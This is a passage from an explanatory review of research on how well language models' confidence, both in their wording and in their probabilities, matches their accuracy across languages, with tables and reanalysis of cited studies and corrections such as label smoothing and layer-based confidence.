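Comparing accuracy between types of marker avoids this problem, because it uses only answers that contain a marker. Rathi and colleagues also made this comparison and found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strengtheners than when it used moderate markers or weakeners, which supports the view that its wording carries some information. But the comparison can't show that English is better than the other languages, because GPT-4o may have used markers on different questions in each language.

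Missing answers affect the Llama results less. Both Llama models produced a marker in at least 99% of English, German and Japanese responses, so the finding that their strengtheners carry almost no information in these languages doesn't depend on a small subset of responses.

### How often each language gets a strengthener

The overconfidence rate doesn't measure how often a model uses strengtheners. A model that wrote "definitely" once in a thousand answers and was wrong that one time would have an overconfidence rate of 100%, but few users would see that answer.

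Among GPT-4o's answers with a usable marker, strengtheners made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of the markers were weakeners, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Multiplying the share of strengtheners by the overconfidence rate gives the share of marked answers that were both emphatic and wrong, which was about 5% in English, 8% in German and 14% in Mandarin. Mandarin users would therefore see roughly three times as many emphatic errors as English users, even though the overconfidence rate was only about 1.6 times as high.

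Rathi and colleagues take the mix of markers as a sign that models follow each language's hedging norms. But the evidence on those norms is uneven, and there are two other possible explanations in the experiment itself.

The prompt may explain some of the differences between languages. Native speakers wrote the ten example phrases separately for each language instead of translating a single set. If the Japanese crowdworkers chose milder wording even for certainty, a model could produce milder Japanese answers just by copying them. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because every prompt had equal numbers of certain and uncertain examples and GPT-4o still used strengtheners in 80% of its marked Mandarin answers. Repeating the experiment with translated examples, or with none, would show how much the phrases matter.

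The other is how the raters labelled the phrases. Four of the five most frequent weak phrases in Japanese end in "to omou" ("I think"), but the raters labelled its closest French and German equivalents moderate. A model that wrote "I think" equally often in all three languages would therefore seem to hedge more in Japanese. The label may correctly reflect how Japanese readers understand the phrase, but the higher share of weakeners would not then show that the model used expressions of doubt more often.

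Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate. It was highest in English and lowest in Mandarin, with French (a kappa of 0.44), German (0.38) and Japanese (0.37) in between. Rathi and colleagues suspect that it was lowest in Mandarin because raters agree most easily on weakeners, and Mandarin had very few of them. Raters generally disagreed most about the line between moderate and strong, which determines which answers count toward the overconfidence rate. If a stricter group of Mandarin raters had moved half the strengtheners into the moderate category, the share of strengtheners would have fallen from 80% to 40%, slightly below the English figure, without any change in what GPT-4o wrote.

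Researchers can avoid these categories by scoring each phrase separately. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines a marker's confidence as the observed accuracy of the answers that contain it. The study covers only English and finds the markers unreliable, but its method needs no raters and would work in any language. Researchers would still need raters to learn how much doubt a Japanese reader takes from "to omou", even if they knew that answers containing it were right 80% of the time.

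### Newer models and unprompted answers

Tests of newer models cover parts of what Rathi and colleagues measured. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for wording. It examined the hedges that models produce without being asked. The study put 142 questions in English to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question came in a complete version and one that lacked a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

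The models gave 75% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

The incomplete questions are a good test because a model that answers one has to guess what the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of them. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. But they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

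Only 2% of the wrong answers contained an assertive phrase such as "definitely". Most of the other unhedged errors were plain statements or contained a mild qualifier such as "likely" or "generally", which Sadi and colleagues do not count as a hedge. An overconfidence rate based on strengtheners would miss nearly all of these errors. Krause and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-3.5, where plain answers probably made up most of the confident ones. Measuring strengtheners shows what happens when a model must say how sure it is, but plain answers are probably the more common problem in ordinary use.

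The exact percentages in this newer study deserve some caution. The prompt told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters, both co-authors, first reached a kappa of only 0.50 on the wording. They then reread the definitions, scored it again and agreed perfectly. As the authors point out, high agreement shows only that the raters applied the same rule. Ordinary readers might interpret the answers differently.

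Newer evidence from several languages concerns errors more than wording. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) used trained classifiers to detect false content in the answers of five open-weight models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination. Rathi and colleagues tested only high-resource languages, so their results may understate the problem in other languages. If a model's accuracy falls but its wording doesn't change, confident errors will rise with the error rate, as they did for GPT-3.5 in Hindi.

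Deployed assistants have serious problems in high-resource languages too. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses from four assistants in 14 languages and found that 45% misrepresented the news, regardless of language. heise's *European Broadcasting Union* adds that the assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, so they almost never avoided an error by refusing. The study did not count epistemic markers, so it doesn't show how certain the faulty answers sounded.

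Some models now answer "unsure" more often when a test allows it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes difficult factual questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of them and gave a wrong answer to 12.1%. The summary calls this well calibrated, but if the remaining 32.7% of answers were right, about 27% of the answers the model gave when it wasn't "unsure" were wrong. These figures don't show how cautiously it worded those answers, and because they combine all 12 languages, they can hide large differences between them.

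## Whether models' numerical confidence is worse outside English

A model that writes "definitely" too often may still assign its answer a low probability, so its numerical confidence needs a separate test. In most models tested so far, numerical confidence has a larger calibration error outside English. But calibration error includes underconfidence as well as overconfidence, and the model with the largest gap between English and other languages tends to be underconfident.

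### Eight models on the same questions

The broadest comparison is *Beyond the Final Layer*, in which Zhou and colleagues tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered human-translated multiple-choice questions from MMMLU, a version of the MMLU test in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. Each prompt contained eight solved examples in the language of the question, and confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

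| Model | ECE, English | ECE, 14 other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
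| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

*Results on MMMLU, 1,000 questions per language*

Seven of the eight models had a higher ECE outside English, though Qwen3's gap was only 1.6 points. Olmo 3 was the exception because it was badly calibrated in English too. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions to estimate the role of chance, the ECE ranges for English and the other languages overlapped for Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Phi-4. AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was lower outside English for all eight models, and the AUROC ranges overlapped only for Olmo 3.

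The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.5% across the 15 languages, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version.

On Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B generally did better in languages with more text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's resource level and the model's AUROC was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation with the Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.59.

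### Problems with the averages

Some of these averages include languages in which the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, so it was probably not choosing an option at all. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Mistral scored below chance in seven languages. Without them, its average ECE outside English falls from 34.2% to 25.8%, close to its 23.9% in English. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance only in Chinese, and leaving Chinese out hardly changes its average.

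Some of the reported ECE values also can't come from the usual formula. The ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese, that distance was about 36 percentage points, but the reported ECE is 41.9 points.

A likely explanation is that the calculation gave every bin the same weight, however few answers it held. If nearly all answers are wrong and each of the ten bins contains a few of them, equal weights produce an ECE of about 50%, close to the 49.7% reported for Mistral in Bengali. With equal weights, a few unusually confident answers could dominate the score, so the fivefold gap between Llama's 4.6% and 23.1% may be exaggerated.

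The Brier score avoids this problem because it has no bins. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.176 in English. If it had given every English answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy of 61%, it would have scored 0.238, so its probabilities were clearly informative. In the other languages it scored about 0.23 on average, roughly what a constant guess would have scored, so its probabilities were barely more useful than knowing its average accuracy.

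### Too much doubt or too much certainty

To find the direction of the error, one has to compare average confidence with accuracy:

| MMMLU | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other languages | 41.2% | 34.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, all 15 languages | 46.2% | 76.9% |

Llama's accuracy was 20 points lower outside English, but its confidence was 24 points lower, so it was underconfident on average. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in both English and other languages. On the Belebele benchmark, Llama was again underconfident, with about 69% of its answers correct and an average confidence of 58%. Aya was again overconfident, with about 68% correct and an average confidence of 83%.

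These errors would affect users in opposite ways. If an app hid every answer with a confidence below 50%, it would hide 79% of Llama's right answers outside English, compared with 26% in English. With Aya, the same app would show many wrong answers in every language. Both models are "worse calibrated" outside English, but only Aya's probabilities would worsen overreliance if people saw them.

Part of Llama's underconfidence may come from how the researchers computed its probabilities. Its average confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, but if the probabilities of four options add up to 1, as the paper says they do, the highest can't be below 25%. Llama must therefore have given some probability to tokens other than the four option letters. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 would raise its confidence and shrink the gap.

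### Good calibration on answers close to guesses

Llama 3.1 8B's best ECE outside English was 8.2%, in Yoruba, a West African language. Its ECE in French was 13.9%. But it got only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions right, compared with 51.3% in French. With 1,000 questions, 27.4% is not clearly better than guessing.

Llama's ECE in Yoruba was low because its accuracy and confidence were both low, with confidence averaging 29.4%. Its confidence was only slightly higher for right answers (31.5% on average) than for wrong ones (28.7%), so it did little to show which were right. The AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.71 in French.

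Aya got 26.4% of the Yoruba questions right, about the same as Llama, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 30.1%. Llama's low confidence is still better than Aya's misplaced certainty, because someone who could see Llama's probabilities would know not to trust its Yoruba answers, while Aya's would probably mislead them.

The pattern extends beyond Yoruba. On Belebele, Llama had a lower ECE in 15 language variants than in English, even though it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly in each of them, compared with 88% in English. Its lowest ECE was 2.1%, in Lao, where it answered 32.5% correctly.

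### When the model writes its own answer

Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident when it chose among options but overconfident when it wrote out its answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the written answers with MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eight languages. They measured the model's confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its written solution. They also prompted it to rate its confidence from 1 to 9 and converted the rating to a probability.

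| Language | Right answers | ECE, token probability | Right answers + ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 18.9% | 84.5% | 12.8% |
| French | 44.8% | 40.1% | 84.9% | 24.4% |
| Thai | 36.4% | 48.4% | 84.8% | 28.8% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 73.3% | 87.3% | 30.4% |

Llama's ECE and accuracy add up to between 84% and 87% in all eight languages. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum is its average confidence. The simplest explanation is that Llama's average token confidence was about 85% in every language, while its accuracy fell from 66% in English to 14% in Bengali.

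The same calculation for MKQA, a set of open questions in seven languages, gives an average confidence of 64% to 69%, but accuracy ranges from 52% in English to 18% in Japanese.

The difference from multiple choice may arise partly because most words in a written solution are easy to predict. A model can assign high probability to fluent Bengali sentences and still get the sum wrong. A multiple-choice answer depends on a single token, so that token's probability reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

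The stated ratings followed accuracy a little better on the mathematics problems. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than the ECE, so Llama's average stated confidence was at least 53% in English and at most 44% in Bengali. Its confidence fell much less than its accuracy did. On MKQA, its stated confidence had an ECE of 55.7% in Japanese. The model was right only 18% of the time, so underconfidence could account for at most 18 points of that error, and most of it was overconfidence.

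A third measure is the probability the model gives to "True" when researchers ask it whether its finished answer is correct. This measure did surprisingly well on the mathematics problems, with an ECE between 9.5% and 17.1% in every language. Zhou and colleagues treat the result as an outlier and suggest that the model responded to the English wording of the follow-up question rather than to the answer in the other language.

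That explanation doesn't fit well. By the same reasoning, the average probability of "True" was at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali, so it did fall with accuracy. But the method was less reliable on MKQA, where its ECE was 19.2% in English and averaged 31.7% across the other languages.

### Stated numbers in five languages

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, compared the same three kinds of confidence in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Their questions covered trivia, mathematics, common sense and science. GPT-4 translated the questions from English, then compared each question's five versions in pairs. The researchers removed a question if more than two of the ten pairs differed in meaning. Language experts checked 50 questions per test and judged at least 94% of the translations correct.

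| ECE | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, token probability | 26.9% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-3.5, stated number | 19.0% | 26.5% | 28.1% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, token probability | 15.0% | 23.1% | 32.7% | 31.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated number | 31.8% | 27.4% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 38.2% |

English had the lowest ECE in every row except the last, where French did better. For Llama, English's ECE was about 16 points lower than the average of the other four languages for token probability, but only 3 points lower for stated numbers, because those were poorly calibrated in English too. For GPT-3.5, English's ECE was about 11 points lower for both. ECE doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

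The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better in English than in the other languages. Averaged over the tests and methods, GPT-3.5's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71 in every language, and Llama's was between 0.64 and 0.68. Both models scored highest in Japanese. The Llama result conflicts with Zhou and colleagues, who found a clear drop outside English for the same model.

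The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. Xue and colleagues removed 762 of the 2,000 trivia questions because GPT-4 couldn't translate them consistently, and these may be the questions on which a model's knowledge differs most between languages. Most of their tests also asked for a written answer instead of a choice among options. Confidence is therefore less informative outside English in the multiple-choice tests, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim.

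Models' stated confidence can be useful in languages other than English even when it is too high or too low overall. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, asked models to rate how hard texts were to read and to state, from 1 to 9, how confident they were that human raters would agree. In 10 of 11 datasets, the most confident quarter of the models' ratings agreed better with human ratings than the least confident quarter did. The 10 included French, Hindi, Arabic and Russian texts.

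The exception was a set of excerpts from Greek history textbooks. The model's average confidence on these was 7.7 out of 9, but its most confident ratings correlated at only 0.11 with the textbook's school grade, compared with 0.41 for its least confident ones. The study can't show whether models state less confidence in other languages than in English, because its main results come from Llama 70B for English texts and Aya 32B for all others.

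### Questions tied to one culture

English may have an advantage partly because most tests start from English questions. Xue and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write questions about the society, history and geography of Britain, the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand. After translation and filtering, they had 857 questions, each in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

Llama 3.1 8B was noticeably more accurate when the prompt's language matched the question's culture, such as Japanese for questions about Japan. Its token probabilities were also better calibrated and more informative in the matching language. The pattern was weaker for the confidence it stated as a number and for the probability it assigned to "True". Xue and colleagues suggest that text in a language contains more about its own culture, and that token probabilities reflect this most directly because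 the model learns them from that text.

They used this finding in a method called native-tone prompting, in which the model identifies the culture a question belongs to and then answers in that culture's language. With this method, the model got 79.5% of the questions right with an ECE of 10.3%. When it answered every question in the best single language, presumably English, it got 77.7% right with an ECE of 12.2%. Unless the model often picked the wrong culture, answering in the local language was only slightly better on average than answering everything in English. GPT-4 wrote the questions, so they may favour facts that are well known in English.

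### Whether the wording follows the confidence

Better probabilities would help chat users only if the model's wording reflected them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* does not compare languages, but its results for individual models show that uncertainty markers can be only loosely related to a model's internal confidence.

GPT-5's average internal confidence when it used a marker such as "likely" was used to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same marker. The typical error was 11 percentage points within the same dataset and 26 points in a different dataset. Someone who had learned from one set of answers how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "likely" could therefore badly misjudge its confidence on another topic.

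Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its markers were harder to tell apart. The standard deviation of their averages was 8% of the mean, compared with 16% for GPT-5. If the mean were 80%, that would be about 6 points for Gemini and 13 for GPT-5.

The confidence behind a marker also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. If a language in which a model knows less has the same effect as a harder dataset, the same marker could stand for less confidence in Yoruba than in English, even if it were translated perfectly. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

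Prompting doesn't easily fix the problem. The study added an instruction to four models' prompts saying that the model had good access to its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brought models' wording, as human readers would judge it, closer to their internal confidence. But in this study, the averages behind different markers moved even closer together. For Qwen3-32B, their standard deviation fell from 17% to 12% of the mean.

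These results suggest that a model's choice of words is an unreliable sign of its internal confidence in any language. For example, GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese doesn't necessarily mean it was less confident in Japanese.

### Which claims of overconfidence hold

Both Zhou and colleagues and Rathi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on translations of MMLU, so its numerical confidence can be roughly compared with the confidence of its wording.

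| Language | Average token confidence | All answers that were right (human translation) | Answers with a strengthener that were right (machine translation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.8% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| French | 41.5% | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| German | 33.8% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| Japanese | 24.0% | 43.0% | 30.4% |

In French, German and Japanese, the model's probabilities were lower than its accuracy, but most of its answers containing words like "definitely" were wrong.

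The prompts and translations differed, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The model got 44% of the German questions right with human translations but only 23% in the test by Rathi and colleagues. This strengthens the suspicion that something was wrong with their German version. But even if 44% of the answers with a strengthener had been right, "definitely" would have been far too strong.

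The evidence that models are overconfident across languages is therefore strongest for the wording of their answers. When models state their confidence as a number, Llama 3.1 8B is overconfident across languages on open questions and mathematics. GPT-3.5 has larger errors outside English, but the results don't show whether it is overconfident or underconfident. When confidence is measured by token probabilities, the result depends on the model and the task. Aya was overconfident on multiple-choice questions in English and other languages, whereas Llama was underconfident on them and overconfident when it wrote its own answers. Neither of the two studies that compare numerical confidence across languages includes a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026, so these findings may not apply to the assistants most people now use.

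## Why confidence changes with the language, and what corrects it

Researchers have several explanations for why a model's confidence matches its accuracy better in some languages than in others. Some involve the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and others involve how the model processes a question or writes an answer in a language other than English. Most lead to a correction, such as changing the training or reading the confidence earlier in the computation. But a correction can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, lowering every confidence value helps an overconfident model regardless of the cause.

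### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can change a model's confidence even in languages that the tuning data doesn't include. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small open models on public instruction datasets in high-resource languages. They tested the models before and after tuning on GlobalMMLU, a version of the MMLU test in 42 languages, and computed confidence from the probabilities of the answer options.

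| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before → after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% → 35.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
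| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

*Averages across the languages of GlobalMMLU*

Tuning raised accuracy by less than 5 points and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in all six cases. The most extreme case is Gemma2-2B in the first row. Before tuning, its average confidence was at most about 38%, since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. If the tuned model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 69%, so confidence rose by more than 30 points while accuracy rose by less than 5.

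The same effect appears in Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data. Tuning increased the model's confidence on Yoruba questions but left its accuracy unchanged.

Tuning doesn't always raise the ECE. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, it lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 15.0% to about 13%. On GlobalMMLU, the large increases come from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, while the ECE of the two larger models rose by 1 to 5 points.

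### Label smoothing

Huang and colleagues corrected the problem with label smoothing, which changes what the model learns from each training example. In ordinary training, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) depends only on the probability of the correct token. It keeps falling until that probability reaches 1, so training can push the model towards complete certainty. Label smoothing moves a small share β of the target probability away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible tokens:

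$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

Here $y$ is the correct token, $q_k$ is the target probability of token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. With four possible tokens and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the correct token and 0.025 for each of the others. A model that gives the correct token 0.99 has a higher loss than one that gives it 0.925.

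With β = 0.1, the ECE was lower than after ordinary tuning in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models, two sets of instructions and two tests. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The method needs no training examples in the affected languages, but developers have to apply it during tuning. Huang and colleagues warn that too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

The comparison before and after tuning is good evidence that tuning raises confidence across languages. The success of label smoothing adds little to that evidence, because smoothing lowers confidence regardless of what raised it. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which earlier theoretical work links to worse calibration, but they did not test this.

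Averages over 42 languages also don't show whether instruction tuning widens the gap between English and other languages. Tuning would widen it by raising confidence in every language but accuracy mainly in English, and the Yoruba result fits that pattern. Llama 3.1 8B fits it less easily, because it was underconfident outside English on translated MMLU questions. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only thing that changes confidence from one language to another.

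### A last layer fitted to English

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the representation it receives from the one below. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. Normally, only the last layer's representation goes on to the output step, which turns it into a probability for every token. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues suspected that English-dominated training had made the last layer a poor source of confidence in other languages, so they applied the output step to each earlier layer as well:

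$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell), \qquad \text{Conf}_\ell(x) = [\mathbf{p}_\ell]_{\hat{y}_L}$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, $W$ is the output step's weight matrix, and $\hat{y}_L$ is the model's final answer. The confidence at layer 24, for example, is the probability that layer 24 assigns to that final answer. Taking the confidence from a different layer doesn't change the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

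In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In many other languages, it was best somewhere between layer 24 and the end, then got worse. All eight model families had this late peak for most languages other than English. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) also found that calibration was often best before the last layer. But in their test of Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele, the best layers were much earlier, around 10 to 17.

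An overconfident model could produce such a peak even if its earlier layers contained no better information. If early layers give the final answer too low a probability and the last layer gives it too high a probability, average confidence will match accuracy somewhere in between. This may explain the most dramatic result in *Beyond the Final Layer*. On mathematics problems in Bengali, Llama got 18% right, and its ECE fell from 66.0% at the last layer to 1.6% at layer 23, but a layer that gave every answer a confidence of 18% would have scored just as well. Confidence here was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer.

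On multiple-choice questions, Llama's last layer was underconfident outside English, so an earlier layer could not have improved the average simply by being less confident. Its earlier layers also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Taking confidence from the single best layer raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. For Aya Expanse 8B, which was overconfident in every language, the same change lowered it slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. Llama's last layer therefore seems to lose information about whether an answer is right, whereas Aya's may simply be too confident.

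It is less clear whether English-dominated training causes the loss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues point out that the best-calibrated layers are those where other researchers have found representations shared across languages. They also note that Llama, which was tuned mostly in English, had the largest gap between English and other languages. The gap was smaller for Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, than for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29. But these models differ in many other ways, and the late peak also appears in Aya, which was designed for many languages. A more direct test would compare the layers of one model before and after tuning on English.

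### Choosing layers for each language

The method that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues built on this finding is called LACE, short for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. It requires a small set of questions with known answers in each language and works in four steps:

1. Compute the ECE of every layer on the questions in that language.
2. Keep the layers that are better calibrated than the last one.
3. For a new question, average the probabilities from those layers.
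4. If needed, adjust the result with a calibrator for that language.

The two calibrators tested were temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities either all more extreme or all less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a never-decreasing curve from confidence to observed accuracy.

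| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE / AUROC | Aya Expanse 8B: ECE / AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% / 0.64 | 24.4% / 0.68 | 23.5% / 0.65 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2% / 0.63 | 9.2% / 0.68 | 19.0% / 0.65 |
| LACE, steps 1 to 3 | 6.0% / 0.73 | 11.4% / 0.68 | 6.1% / 0.79 |
| LACE, isotonic regression | 3.1% / 0.69 | 3.5% / 0.67 | 2.8% / 0.79 |

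*Averages across languages on MMMLU*

Without a calibrator, LACE reduced the ECE by almost three quarters and improved AUROC for both Llama models. For Aya, isotonic regression on the last layer did better than LACE alone, as one would expect if Aya's confidence is mostly just too high.

The last row makes the earlier layers look more useful than they are. LACE has a separate calibrator for each language, while the last-layer version in the second row has one for all languages. Some of LACE's advantage could come from adjusting each language separately, which a developer could also do with the last layer. The Brier score also improved much less than the ECE, falling from 0.230 to 0.205 for the smaller Llama without a calibrator.

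LACE adds little computation because the model computes all its layers anyway. Mistakes in identifying the language also do little harm. When the researchers replaced the language labels of some questions at random, the results barely got worse, probably because related languages use many of the same layers.

LACE helps less with written answers, and it worsens calibration in English. On the mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 38.4% to 19.3% in other languages but rose from 14.8% to 18.1% in English. On open questions, it fell from 25.7% to 21.1% in other languages and rose from 15.5% to 18.2% in English. More than a third of the reduction in the gap between English and other languages on open questions came from worse English scores. A developer who knows that a question is in English would do better to keep using the last layer.

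### A probe trained on French

LACE needs questions with known answers in every language, which may be hard to find for languages with little text. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, asked whether a method trained on one language would work in others. They used a probe, a small model that predicts a property of a larger one from its internal representations. Their probe takes a weighted average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ of the representations at all layers and turns it into a probability that the answer is right:

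$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{v}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{v}$, the constant $b$ and each layer's share in the average. The researchers trained the probe on French questions and used it in five other languages without further training. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on open questions, with the probe applied to the last token of each answer.

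| Language | Answers that were right | AUROC | AUROC compared with a probe trained on that language | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | – | 12% |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | −0.01 | 20% |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | +0.01 | 16% |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | −0.09 | 24% |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | −0.08 | 22% |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | −0.23 | 16% |

The French-trained probe separated right answers from wrong ones as well in Spanish as in French, and almost as well in Russian. It did much worse in Japanese, even though a probe trained on Japanese answers worked very well. Qwen3's representations of Japanese answers therefore contain information about whether the answers are right, but partly in a form that the French-trained probe can't use.

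Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that discrimination declines roughly with the distance between languages, while calibration depends more on whether the model is about as accurate in the new language as in the training language. A probe that has learned how often French answers are right will predict a similar share of right answers in other languages. The probe's calibration was worst in Russian on a second set of questions, where its ECE was 42% but its AUROC was still 0.72.

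The ECE values in the table are less impressive than they look, because the model got so few answers right. Giving every Japanese answer zero confidence would produce an ECE of 12%, lower than the probe's 16%. The probe was still far better calibrated than Qwen3's stated numerical confidence, which had an ECE of 59% in Spanish, 61% in Russian and 72% in Japanese. Since only 12% of the Japanese answers were right, nearly all of the 72% must be overconfidence.

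Removing middle layers from the probe's average made its predictions worse in the new languages. Removing late layers sometimes improved them, probably because late layers contain details specific to French. These results support the view that languages share information about correctness in the middle of the model and that later layers are more tied to one language. They don't show that English in particular shapes the last layer.

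All six languages are fairly high-resource and five are European, so the probe may do worse for a language such as Yoruba. Like LACE, the probe needs access to the model's internal representations, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

### Understanding the question or writing the answer

A model might be poorly calibrated in a language because it misunderstands the questions, in which case translating them into English should help. Or it might understand the questions but have trouble reasoning and writing in that language. Reasoning in English about the original questions should help with that.

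Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, tested the second correction in 22 languages with nine ways of estimating uncertainty. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. When they reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially and the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models largely understand low-resource languages but have trouble generating text in them.

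Some evidence from another study fits this conclusion. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which tests how much models depend on their written reasoning, models produced valid reasoning and an answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones.

However, better uncertainty estimates are weak evidence of understanding. A model that misreads a question can still estimate its uncertainty well if the difficulty shows up in its reasoning. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that, while reasoning about a question in Swahili, expressed uncertainty about the wording and considered other readings, then misunderstood the question and got it wrong. Reasoning in English could make such doubts easier to detect without making the question easier to understand.

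Mitra and Agrawal tested the first correction and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that comprehension is often the main bottleneck in lower-resource languages. They gave models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English translation, or in both. The instructions were always in English, and the models chose an option without writing out their reasoning. The results below are averages for Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages in their low-resource group.

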